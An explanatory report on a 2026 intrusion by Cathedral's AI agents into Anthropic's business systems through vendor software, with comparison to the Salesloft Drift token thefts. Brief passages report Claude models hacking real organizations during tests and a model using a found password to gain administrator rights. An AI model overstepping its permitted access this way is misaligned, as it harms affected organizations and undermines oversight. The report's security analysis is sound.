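# Cathedral's 2026 intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

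## Who was involved and what happened

In October 2026 Cathedral, an American security startup, told the AI company Anthropic that Cathedral researchers had got into some of Anthropic's internal business systems and reached data there. The researchers had used AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction between steps. The agents got in through programs that Anthropic buys from other companies, not through Anthropic's own Claude models. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion. The two companies disagree about how serious it was, whether Cathedral followed Anthropic's rules for outside testers, and whether Cathedral disclosed everything it did. The Washington Post made the episode public on October 26, 2026.

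### The two companies

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, develops the Claude AI models and sells access to them.

Cathedral, also known as Cathedral Systems, is a cybersecurity startup that offers AI security tools to the US government and to companies. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's since-disbanded cost-cutting office, founded it only months before the intrusion, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. The Next Web's *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* and Jeans, writing for Reuters, both describe a plan to win government contracts for offensive and defensive cyber operations.

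### Testing by permission

Cathedral did the work under Anthropic's bug bounty program, a company's standing offer to let outsiders test its systems under set rules and to pay them for flaws they report. The program's scope lists the systems and methods that testers may use. These programs often include a safe harbor, which is the company's promise not to take legal action against testers who keep to the rules. Testers want that promise because their work is technically much like a criminal's. They look for a weakness, use it, and see what they can reach. The main difference is that testers have permission, which covers only what is in scope.

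Reporters disagree on what to call Anthropic's program. The fullest account outside the Post, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) from the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网), calls it a bug bounty program. Chowdhary and Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* call it a vulnerability disclosure program, a label companies often use for programs that don't pay. Cathedral says it reported its findings through the program, while Anthropic complains that Cathedral did not fully follow the program's rules.

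According to 凤凰网, people familiar with the matter said that Cathedral, a startup, chose Anthropic because it wanted to highlight the security problems facing the leading American AI developers.

### The intrusion

The agents exploited flaws in business software bought from outside vendors for sales, personnel, IT or office work. Anthropic is one of several companies that use these products, according to 凤凰网.

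Software like this interests an intruder because of its integrations, which are standing connections that let one program read or change data in another on a company's behalf. Suppose a company buys a tool that transcribes sales calls, and lets it file transcripts in the company's shared folders and post summaries to the staff chat. The tool then holds a standing credential for each. An intruder who finds a flaw in the tool may be able to use those credentials to read whatever the tool has permission to read, without attacking the folders or the chat. This route is an access path, a chain of weaknesses and permissions that leads from outside a company to its internal data.

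According to Le Monde Informatique, Cathedral's agents automated the search for access paths through applications connected to Anthropic's internal systems. Neither the vendors' names nor the flaws are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the paths the agents found resembled the transcription example. Cathedral says the agents found a way in after running for less than 12 hours, though that figure depends on what counts as the start of the run.

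Cathedral describes what the researchers reached by type of document, while Anthropic describes it by system. Cathedral's draft report on the work lists meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages about Anthropic's advanced models on the company's Slack. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Post the researchers had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic added that these systems held some business contact details for customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. The two lists are compatible, since a personnel system would be expected to hold salary details, and none of the coverage reports Anthropic denying that the researchers saw the documents Cathedral lists.

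Anthropic says the researchers did not reach customers' messages to Claude, Claude's replies, the company's source code or its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Anthropic's account does not conflict with Cathedral's claims as reported in the press, which include none of these things.

Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the researchers' access. It also says it closed the access paths, informed federal officials, and switched off the affected software until the vendors confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. It says it has found no sign that anyone other than Cathedral used the flaws. Cathedral says it notified the vendors and is withholding their names for security reasons. Most of these details come from only one of the two companies.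 They are included in the common account because the other company has not publicly contradicted them, which is weaker support than confirmation.

### Dates

The order of events is reasonably clear, although only the public part has exact dates.

- Before the report to Anthropic, on days that neither company has published: Cathedral's researchers test Anthropic's systems, and their agents find a way in.
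- Earlier in October 2026, day unpublished: Cathedral reports its findings to Anthropic through the bug bounty program.
- October 26: The Washington Post publishes its exclusive, based on Cathedral's draft report and on statements from Anthropic. Late that evening, US time, Chowdhary follows in the trade outlet Techreport.
- October 28: The story spreads through the technology press and abroad. Tangermann covers it for Futurism. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, does so for TechRadar, and Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, for eSecurity Planet. Le Monde Informatique reports it in France, and in Peru the news site behind Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) does the same.
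- October 29: 凤凰网 publishes its long account in Beijing.
- November 2: OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, announces that Cathedral will help test its own defenses.

A security sprint is a limited period in which staff and invited outsiders concentrate on finding and fixing security flaws. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an earlier sprint in which the company put more than 250 people to work and used its newest cybersecurity models to find, check and repair flaws across its own systems. In *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI*, OpenAI said that Cathedral's researchers would work alongside its teams in the next sprint, using OpenAI's models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) gives the same date for the announcement as the last entry.

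Cathedral almost certainly disclosed the intrusion to Anthropic earlier in October 2026, before the public learned of it on October 26. By the time the story broke, Anthropic had cut off the researchers, the security executive Alex Stamos had reviewed the draft report for the Post, and copies were circulating in the federal government. All of that would hardly have fit into the day of publication. Chowdhary writes that Cathedral "disclosed it on October 26, 2026", which is right only for the public disclosure. 凤凰网 gives conflicting dates. Its opening sentence puts the disclosure to Anthropic on October 29, the date of the article itself, but a later paragraph has Cathedral saying that it disclosed the findings earlier in the month.

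Cathedral's report therefore reached Anthropic between October 1 and October 25. Neither company has published the dates when testing began, when the agents got in, when Anthropic told federal officials, or when the vendors finished their repairs. Testing may have begun before October. Anthropic's spokesperson said that monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, "and we shut off their access the same day". That could mean the day of the alert or the day of the report. If those were different days, the researchers may have kept their access for some time after the first alert.

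Because the dates are missing, nobody outside the two companies can work out how long the researchers were inside Anthropic's systems, how much warning Anthropic had, or how long the flaws in the vendors' products went unfixed. Those vendors' other customers may also have been exposed.

### Who holds the evidence

Almost everything the public knows comes from one article in the Post, which saw Cathedral's draft, obtained Anthropic's statements, and asked Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI coding company Cognition, to read the draft and comment. Tangermann, 凤凰网, Le Monde Informatique and Crónica Viva all credit the Post. Chowdhary attributes the claims to the draft without naming the newspaper, but quotes Anthropic in nearly the same words that it gave to the Post. Agreement among these five articles therefore doesn't independently confirm the claims. The articles are useful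 for details that one writer kept and another dropped, but wording drifts through retelling and translation. For instance, Crónica Viva lists the salaries and Slack messages as data the agents reached, whereas Le Monde Informatique describes them as "potentially" accessible. Checking the draft would settle which claim Cathedral makes.

The draft is not public. Le Monde Informatique mentions Cathedral's preliminary report, but its link leads to a Quartz news story. No final version is known, nor is any statement about the episode on Anthropic's website. Cathedral's spokesperson declined to comment, so its account comes mainly from the draft.

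| Evidence | Who controls it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral's draft report | Cathedral; the Post, Stamos and some federal officials have also had access | Extracts and summaries in the press |
| Cathedral's records of what its agents did | Cathedral | Nothing |
| Anthropic's access logs and monitoring alerts | Anthropic | Anthropic's statements about them |
| The report filed through the bug bounty program | Cathedral and Anthropic | Nothing beyond the fact that Cathedral filed it |
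| Details of the flaws and the repairs | The unnamed vendors, and in part both companies | Nothing |
| The outside review | Stamos, who worked from the draft | His comments to the Post |
| The plan for the security sprint | OpenAI and Cathedral | OpenAI's announcement |

Anthropic's logs are probably the most important records. Such logs normally show which account opened which file and when, so a complete set could show how much the researchers looked at and how long they stayed. Comparing the logs with the report Cathedral filed could also test Anthropic's charge that Cathedral did not disclose all of its activity. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome, and it has released conclusions drawn from its monitoring, not the records themselves. Logs also have gaps, and if some of the activity took place inside a vendor's product, the vendor may hold some of the records.

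Neither 凤凰网 nor Chowdhary names the AI model that ran Cathedral's agents, gives the number of agents, or says how often a person stepped in to steer them. Cathedral's own records would answer these questions. Anthropic's logs could not answer most of them, because a request from an agent can look much the same as one from a person at a keyboard. Cathedral, which sells AI security tools, is therefore the only first-hand source on how much of the intrusion was the work of AI.

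## What Cathedral's draft report says

In the draft, Cathedral describes what its agents did at Anthropic and then argues that American technology companies are badly exposed. According to the Post's account of the draft, the agents used flaws in vendors' administrative and sales software to reach meeting transcripts, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

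It is unclear whether the agents opened these documents or only gained permission to. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026) lists information they were able to access, which could mean either. If the agents opened a salary file, someone at Cathedral may have read it or kept a copy. Otherwise, the file was exposed but perhaps nobody looked at it. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, and a tester with that aim might well stop after confirming that it could open a file.

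Only the Slack messages clearly concern Anthropic's technology, though the meeting transcripts might too. The press accounts give the subject of the Slack messages but not their content, so the messages could contain anything from a training method to a complaint about a launch date. Pay and job-offer details are sensitive for the people involved, but they would not help anyone build a model.

### How a vendor's flaw exposes its customers

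A company can defend its own systems well and still lose data through a vendor's integration. The vendor's tool usually connects with a token, a string of characters it presents in place of a password. An administrator at the customer sees a list of what the tool will be able to read or change and approves it, and the customer's sales database, for example, then issues the token. Many services do this through a standard called OAuth. The vendor keeps the token on its own servers, and the tool can connect at any time without anyone at the customer logging in, until the token expires or someone revokes it.

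The database checks that the token is valid, but it often cannot verify who is presenting it, so whoever controls the vendor's side gets the vendor's access. The customer's passwords and login codes are little help, because they are checked only when a person logs in, and a program with a valid token skips that step. The intruder's requests also arrive under the vendor's name, mixed with the vendor's normal traffic, so the customer may not notice them.

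The token gives access only to what the administrator approved, and revoking it ends that access. But administrators often approve more than a tool needs, and a vendor with many customers holds tokens for all of them.

Cathedral's description fits either a flaw that lets an outsider reach a vendor's central systems, and so potentially every customer's tokens, or one that opens only a single customer's account. Anthropic kept the affected software switched off until the vendors confirmed their repairs, which suggests that at least part of the problem was something only the vendors could fix.

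### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Investigators have documented one large case of this kind in detail. Drift, made by Salesloft, was an AI sales chat tool that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many connected it to Salesforce, the platform where they kept customer records. According to the client alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had got into its development platform between March and June 2025 and stolen the tokens that linked Drift to other applications.

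*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat intelligence group, dates the thefts from Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. It attributes them to the stolen Drift tokens, not to any flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20.

In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Austin Larsen, one of the Google analysts, put the number of "potentially impacted organizations" at over 700. SC World's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign* says more than 700 organizations were affected, without the qualifier "potentially." Tyler McLellan, another Google analyst, told CyberScoop that the thieves could use a single token stolen from Salesloft to access the tokens of any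 organization linked to Drift.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure and security company, published a detailed account of its own breach. An intruder used a stolen Drift credential to enter its Salesforce account on August 12 and spent parts of the next two days exploring it. On August 17 the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the copying job. Cloudflare first heard of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on August 23, and its staff reconstructed what happened from other logs.

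The thefts also show how permissions limit an intruder. On August 28, Larsen and colleagues added that the thieves had used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's office software. The owners of those accounts had connected them to Drift, and the tokens gave no access to other accounts at the same companies.

Anthropic's case may have worked differently. The Drift thieves were criminals who used stolen tokens, while Cathedral was testing under a bug bounty program and says only that its agents used flaws in vendors' software. Still, the thefts show that the general route Cathedral describes can expose well-defended companies.

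### The warning to American companies

Cathedral argues in the draft that weaknesses in ordinary business software can compromise the infrastructure of even the most advanced organizations, and that every company in the United States should treat this as a warning. 凤凰网 reports a further claim that the findings expose a serious gap between new attack capabilities and the defenses around the country's most vulnerable technology.

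The warning about business software is sound, but it was not new in October 2026. More than a year earlier, the Drift thieves had stolen from Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products. Cory Michal, the chief security officer of the software security firm AppOmni, said then that most companies had long overlooked the abuse of tokens like the ones the thieves used. Chowdhary overstates the warning by writing that every company that buys software from vendors now has the same exposure. A company that grants few permissions and checks them often has much less to lose than one that lets every sales tool read its internal chat.

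Cathedral's claim about a gap between attack and defense is harder to support from this episode. It needs evidence that AI agents did something older methods could not, or did it far faster or more cheaply. The Drift thieves automated their copying with a Python tool, and neither Larsen and colleagues nor Cloudflare mention AI agents on the attackers' side. Those thieves had access to Salesloft's development platform for months, so agents that could find a comparable way in within a day would be a serious change. But the press accounts of the draft don't report how long the same researchers would have taken with ordinary tools, or how the agents fared against other companies. As Le Monde Informatique points out, agents still need an exploitable flaw and suitable permissions.

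Better evidence for the general claim exists outside the draft. Chowdhary recalls Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organizations. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked real organizations in three incidents during the company's own tests.

### From business data to critical technology

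Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated what its findings mean for national security. Cathedral reached business data, and the two companies disagree about whether this shows a danger to critical technology. The answer depends on what an intruder could do next.

A senior Trump administration official, who spoke to the Post anonymously, took Cathedral's side. In 凤凰网's account, the official was shocked at how quickly the researchers had got into a company that, in the official's view, controls something close to nuclear weapons material. Tangermann quotes the official as saying that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, the Chinese were potentially not far behind. The nuclear comparison assumes that the researchers got near the dangerous material, but Cathedral claims only the equivalent of reaching a nuclear site's personnel office and some of its staff's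 mail. The point about China is stronger, because a foreign intelligence service with more people and no program rules to follow could presumably have read the same documents. The official was not neutral, though, since federal agencies had hired Cathedral and the administration was in an open dispute with Anthropic.

Business records can contain keys to other systems. Larsen and colleagues judged that the Drift thieves were mainly after credentials, because the thieves searched the copied records for passwords and for keys to cloud accounts. Cloudflare found 104 API tokens, which are keys that let a program use its services, in the support cases that the thieves had taken from it. It replaced them all, saw no suspicious activity with any of them, and found that the thieves had not compromised its services or infrastructure.

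None of the press accounts describes Cathedral finding a working credential in Anthropic's transcripts or messages, or trying one on the systems that hold source code or model weights. Without that step, the draft's claim about Anthropic's "infrastructure" depends on a broad sense of the word, which Europa Press and 凤凰网 both use in translation. Cloudflare lost data from a business system and still reported that its infrastructure was intact. By that usage, Cathedral has not shown that it compromised Anthropic's infrastructure.

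The messages might be valuable in themselves, because a rival that read a clear description of a successful training method could use it without breaking into anything else. An Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September 2026 had, according to 凤凰网, criticized the company for relying on conventional commercial software while handling dangerous AI, and written on X that a private company's Slack channels were no place to launch such technology. These comments suggest that important work does pass through Slack, but they don't show that any of it was in the messages Cathedral's agents reached.

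Intruders can also use personal details against staff. A spy agency could use pay and job-offer records to decide whom to approach, or to write a convincing false message. After the Drift thefts, Cloudflare similarly warned that the thieves would probably use the stolen information in targeted attacks on the affected companies' customers. Using personal details this way is slow and may fail, but it requires only the kinds of data on Cathedral's list.

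The press accounts do not make clear why the researchers went no further than the business systems. If they tried to move from there toward the weights and failed, that would be good evidence for Anthropic. If they chose to stop, we can infer little about whether a less restrained intruder could have reached the weights. Anthropic's statement that the researchers did not reach source code or weights describes what happened, while the official was worried about what someone else might do.

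First accounts of an intrusion can also be too narrow. On August 26, 2025, Larsen and colleagues reported Salesloft's view that the thefts had not affected customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. Two days later they reported that the thieves had compromised other integrations too, and advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

The public evidence favors Anthropic's view that the implications were "overstated". Cathedral made the larger claim, and nothing in the press shows a link between the data it reached and the technology it says was at risk. The intrusion did have some implications, however. A foreign government would want to read a leading AI developer's internal messages about its advanced models, and Cathedral's findings suggest that one might have been able to.

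### What outsiders can learn from the draft

Cathedral's claims about the route through vendors' software and the general kind of system involved are the best supported, because Anthropic confirmed the intrusion despite having strong reasons to deny it. The finer details rest on Cathedral's word and on what the Post chose to print. The draft may contain logs and technical details that the Post left out.

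Cloudflare's account of the Drift theft gives an idea of what a well-documented intrusion looks like.

| Question | Cloudflare's published account | Cathedral's draft, as the press relayed it |
|---|---|---|
| When was the intruder inside? | August 12 to 17, 2025, with logins timed to the second | No dates |
| Whose product was involved? | Salesloft's Drift, through its link to Salesforce | Cathedral withholds the vendors' names |
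| What did the intruder take or reach? | Text of support cases, without attachments | Transcripts, pay and job-offer details, Slack messages |
| How many records? | No total for the cases | No total |
| Did the data contain credentials? | Yes, 104 API tokens | No mention |
| What tools did the intruder use? | A secret-scanning program and several scripts, identified from logs | AI agents, with no model named |

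Cathedral's list doesn't let a reader estimate how much was taken, because details of salaries could mean one employee's salary or the whole company's payroll. Cloudflare doesn't give a count of the support cases either, but it describes which part of its system the thief copied, so a reader can judge roughly how much it lost.

The agents' role is just as unclear. Chowdhary calls them autonomous and attributes the claim to Cathedral. 凤凰网 and Europa Press report only that the researchers ran AI agents. Cathedral could truthfully say that its agents found the way in whether a researcher picked every target and checked every result or gave one instruction and left the agents to work overnight. Only the second case would be strong evidence that AI agents can break into a company largely by themselves.

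## What Anthropic and an outside reviewer say

Anthropic responded to Cathedral's draft with a statement to the Post, and a spokesperson added details. Most of the company's claims could be checked against access logs, security alerts and messages to vendors and officials, but no press account mentions anyone outside Anthropic examining those records. Some claims are still easier to believe than others, because Cathedral had good reason to contradict them and did not.

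### The data the researchers reached

In Tangermann and Chowdhary's wording, Anthropic confirmed a "limited set" of systems, which suggests a small number. 凤凰网's wording is closer to "limited parts" of those systems. The difference matters because a limited set could still include everything in each system. "IT" is also vague. It could mean a list of staff laptops or the tool that resets staff passwords, and access to the password tool would be much more worrying.

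| Data | Cathedral's draft, as the press relayed it | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and job offers | Lists details of both | Confirms access to personnel systems, without mentioning pay |
| Meeting transcripts | Lists them | No mention |
| Slack messages about advanced models | Lists them | No mention |
| Business contacts at customers and partners | No mention | Says the systems held some |
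| Basic user account records | No mention | Says the systems held some |
| Customers' messages to Claude and its replies | No claim | Says the researchers did not reach them |
| Source code and model weights | No claim | Says the researchers did not reach them |

The Slack messages and meeting transcripts do not clearly fit Anthropic's account. Few people would call a staff chat a sales, personnel or IT system, though a tool of one of those kinds may have had permission to read it. Anthropic may have described only the systems the researchers broke into, and not what those systems were connected to. Someone who read only that description would probably not guess that messages about advanced models were involved. The logs of the vendors' products and of Slack would show what the researchers opened, but no outsider is known to have seen either.

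Chowdhary writes that the researchers never reached "customer conversations." 凤凰网 reports more narrowly that they did not reach the messages customers send to Anthropic's models. The narrower claim is safer, because some of the meeting transcripts may well record conversations between customers and Anthropic's sales staff.

It is harder to prove that the researchers did not reach something. To rule out access to the model weights, Anthropic would have to list every credential the researchers could have picked up, work out where each one is valid, and search the logs of the systems that hold the weights for any use of those credentials. That search is convincing only if the logs are complete. Anthropic could provide stronger evidence by showing that its business systems have no connection to the weights. It has published neither. But Cathedral wanted to draw attention to the security problems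 of AI developers, and would have gained a great deal by reporting that its agents had reached source code or weights. The press accounts include no such claim, so Anthropic is probably right that the agents did not reach them.

### Detection and repair

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" but does not say how much or which activity. It also says the researchers first spent days attacking its software directly, without success. The alerts may have concerned those failed attacks, which are often more conspicuous than requests made with a valid credential. In that case, Anthropic could have missed the intrusion itself until Cathedral reported it. The alerts and their timestamps would show whether it did, but only Anthropic is known to have them.

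"The same day" also leaves open whether the intrusion ended because of Anthropic's monitoring or because Cathedral reported it. Cathedral should know when it filed its report and when its access stopped working, so it could challenge Anthropic on this point.

Anthropic switched the vendors' software back on after the vendors confirmed their repairs, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic's settings history and the vendors' messages would show whether this is true. A vendor could confirm the story publicly, but only by identifying itself as a source of the flaws. The press accounts don't report whether Anthropic tested the repairs or relied on the vendors' confirmation. Switching off sales or personnel software disrupts a company's work, so Anthropic's decision to do so suggests that it took the flaws seriously, whatever it thought of Cathedral's conclusions.

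The spokesperson also said, "we have no evidence that anyone exploited these vulnerabilities outside of Cathedral." Anthropic can search its own logs for this, but not those of the vendors' other customers. Its records would have to go back to when the flaws first appeared, and intruders can delete records, as the Drift thief did at Cloudflare. Still, people who know exactly which flaw to look for should find more than routine monitoring does. The claim is credible for Anthropic's own systems, but it is weak evidence about anyone else's.

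The claim that Anthropic told federal officials would be the easiest for outsiders to check, because the officials would have their own record of it. No official has publicly confirmed the claim, and Anthropic has not named the agency it told. The senior administration official who spoke to the Post said that Cathedral's report was circulating in the government, but officials could have got the report from Cathedral, which works for three federal agencies.

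Anthropic has been more open about other incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how the three intrusions by Claude models that it disclosed in July happened and what the company was changing. Anthropic had found them by reviewing transcripts of its tests. A similar post about Cathedral could give the dates and identify the activity that the monitoring missed. Anthropic may have withheld these details to protect the vendors' other customers, but that reason weakens once the vendors fix the flaws.

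### Stamos's review

Alex Stamos, Cognition's security chief, reviewed the draft for the Post. He previously directed the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms. According to 凤凰网, Stamos said the researchers had found a significant problem, and he described the risk from outside applications connected to a company's systems as widespread and hard to manage. But he also thought the findings exposed lapses in how Anthropic managed its vendors, and that the company could have done better.

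Tangermann attributes a broader criticism to "experts," who say the hack shows a glaring gap in how AI developers manage outside software. 凤凰网 names only Stamos, who criticizes Anthropic there. Stamos has some stake in the matter, since Cognition's coding agent, Devin, competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, but he did not single Anthropic out as unusually careless.

Stamos's judgment is the best outside support for Cathedral's basic finding, because an experienced security officer can tell from a draft whether the route it describes makes technical sense and whether the access would matter. Anthropic also complains that Cathedral did not disclose all its activity, which Stamos could not check from the draft alone. 凤凰网 does not report that he endorsed the claims about national security or about a gap between attack and defense.

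His criticism of Anthropic is plausible because the customer sets a tool's permissions. If a sales tool could read discussions of advanced models, someone at Anthropic had probably approved that access.

### An earlier case involving a vendor

Anthropic had an earlier problem with a vendor's security in April 2026, involving Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organizations because it could enable dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source and documents it had seen.

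One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group still had to find the model, and Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that they guessed its online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. They had learned the naming pattern from data stolen from Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. The data thieves had got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool the company used.

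Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Tom's Hardware reported that the group asked Mythos only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice. Monitoring for attempted cyberattacks could easily miss users like these, which is a reason for caution when a company says it has seen no sign of an intruder.

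The April group could use a restricted model, which brought it closer to dangerous technology than Cathedral is known to have come, although using a model through someone else's account does not provide a copy of its weights. Cathedral's researchers reached Anthropic's internal business data, which the April group is not known to have seen. In both cases, the weakness lay partly with another company that Anthropic relied on. That supports Stamos's criticism, but two cases are too few to show that Anthropic manages its vendors worse than other AI developers do.

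### Coxon's criticism

The employee who criticized Anthropic's use of commercial software when resigning in September was Coxon, whose first name 凤凰网 gives as Jacob. Coxon accused the company of handling dangerous AI irresponsibly and of making an arrogant gamble. The complaint came about a month before the public learned of Cathedral's intrusion.

Only part of Coxon's criticism is clearly about security. The objection to conventional commercial software fits Cathedral's findings well, but the remark that such technology should not be launched from a private company's Slack channels may be about who gets to decide. On that reading, Coxon objected to a company's staff making such decisions among themselves, which a more secure chat program would not have changed.

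### The securities filing and the training delay

When the story broke, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to play down the intrusion. It filed its *S-1*, the registration statement required for such a sale, on October 26, the same day as the Post's article, and amended it on November 2, 10 and 17. The price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) was $70 to $78 a share. At the midpoint, the offering and a private share sale would together raise about $84.6 billion after costs, according to 梁 (2026) in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*.

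A statement in the filing about the intrusion would carry more weight than a spokesperson's remarks, because investors can sue a company that misstates or omits important facts in a registration statement. It is unconfirmed whether the November 2 version mentions the intrusion. The summary at the top of *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) lists the quarter's results, commitments to buy computing power and new text on AI safety, but does not mention Cathedral.

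The filing does discuss other security incidents, which readers could confuse with this one. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that the filing's original version disclosed incidents in which four AI models accessed outside systems during security tests. 梁 highlights a passage in the November 10 version about a model that used a password it had found to gain administrator rights. These passages describe what AI models did during tests or other work, whereas Cathedral's researchers set out to get into Anthropic from outside.

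If the filing doesn't mention Cathedral, Anthropic and its lawyers most likely thought the intrusion would not matter much to investors. The omission would not settle the argument about national security, because messages that matter little to investors could still be valuable to a foreign government.

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, which is the work of making AI models behave as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

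According to Radar Digital, the October 26 filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model. If this was the same delay, Anthropic decided on it before the public knew about Cathedral, though perhaps after Cathedral's private report earlier that month. So the dates don't rule out a connection, but there is no public evidence of one, and Amodei's statement is direct evidence against it.

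## What "under 12 hours" measures

Cathedral's draft report said the intrusion took under 12 hours, and most headlines repeated the number. But reporters used it to time different events, and Anthropic says the researchers had already spent days trying another route without success.

### Versions of the claim

Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, retold the Post's story for Gizmodo on the day it appeared, and other outlets followed over the next three days. Their accounts of what Cathedral did within 12 hours run roughly from narrow to broad:

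- In 凤凰网's summary of the draft, Cathedral ran its agents and found an access path.
- In Chowdhary's text, the agents found access paths into Anthropic's internal business systems.
- In Yildirim's text, the agents found paths to sensitive information, including salaries and Slack messages.
- In a social media post by the Post's reporter, they penetrated the systems, including Slack channels.
- In Tangermann's text, the agents exploited the flaws to access the transcripts, the details of salaries and job offers, and the Slack messages.
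- In Abdullahi's headline, the agents breached Anthropic's business systems, and in Fadilpašić's, the startup claims to have hacked Anthropic. Both headlines give the time as 12 hours, without "under."

"Found an access path" and "breached the systems" may describe the same moment, because a tester usually confirms that a path works by following it, at least until a login succeeds or a list of files appears. Reading salaries and staff messages is a further step that could take minutes or days. Tangermann clearly includes that step in the 12 hours, and the reporter's post can be read that way too.

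The narrow version is probably closest to what Cathedral claimed. 凤凰网, Chowdhary and Yildirim all wrote that the agents "found" something. All three accounts seem to be based on the Post's article, so the word most likely comes from that article and perhaps from the draft. The reporter's broader version deserves some weight because the Post had the draft, but the reporter could easily have lost the distinction in a short post.

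Some headlines go further than their articles, so they don't help establish what the 12 hours measures. Yildirim writes that the agents found paths in less than 12 hours, but the subheading says they hacked into Anthropic in that time. 凤凰网's headline likewise says Cathedral broke into the internal systems, but the article's first paragraph gives the same time for finding a path.

"Under 12 hours" is also an upper limit. A three-hour run would fit it, though a company that wanted to show off its agents would presumably have given a lower limit, such as "under four hours."

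### Four intervals

At least four lengths of time could answer the question of how long the intrusion took.

| Interval | From | To | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole effort | The researchers' first attempt on any Anthropic system | The agents find a way in | No total; Anthropic says several days of failed attempts came before the successful one |
| The successful run | Cathedral launches the agents | The agents find a way in | Under 12 hours, according to Cathedral |
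| First access to reading data | The agents find a way in | An agent or a researcher opens the first internal document | None |
| First access to cut-off | The agents find a way in | Anthropic shuts off the access | None |

Of the four, only the successful run has a published figure in hours. It is the most useful for judging the agents, but the whole effort is a better guide to what an attacker would have to spend.

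Defenders care more about what happens after the agents get in. Until an intruder reads something, an alarm can still prevent a leak. After that, the sooner defenders cut off access, the less the intruder can copy. Anthropic's remark that it shut off access "the same day" doesn't establish how long the agents had access, because it doesn't include when they got in.

These intervals can differ greatly within one case. The Drift thief at Cloudflare waited five days before copying the support cases, then copied them in about three minutes. A headline could defensibly have given either figure as the time the hack took.

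As an invented example, suppose the researchers attacked Anthropic's own software for four full days without getting in. They then launched agents against the vendors' tools, and the agents found a way in after 11 hours. The whole effort would have taken 4 × 24 + 11 = 107 hours, and "under 12 hours" would describe only the last stage, about a tenth of the total.

Suppose the agents opened the first salary file 30 hours after getting in, and Anthropic cut them off 10 hours later. Cathedral's narrow claim would still be true, but Tangermann's version would be false, because the researchers would have had access for 40 hours, more than three times the figure in the headlines.

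The total also depends on whether Anthropic's "several days" means calendar days or working days, and it could mean either. If the four days were eight-hour working days, the failed attempts took 32 hours and the whole effort took 43.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's spokesperson said that Cathedral spent several days trying to break directly into Anthropic's own software, failed, and then turned to the vendors' tools. Cathedral's figure of under 12 hours covers the run that worked, so both accounts can be true. The press accounts don't report Cathedral denying the earlier failed attempts or Anthropic disputing the length of the successful run.

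Cathedral stressed the short run, which makes its agents look powerful, and Anthropic stressed the days of failure, which make its own software look strong. Anthropic can see when requests reached its systems, but not when Cathedral launched its agents or how long they spent on preparation that never touched Anthropic's systems. Cathedral should have all of these times.

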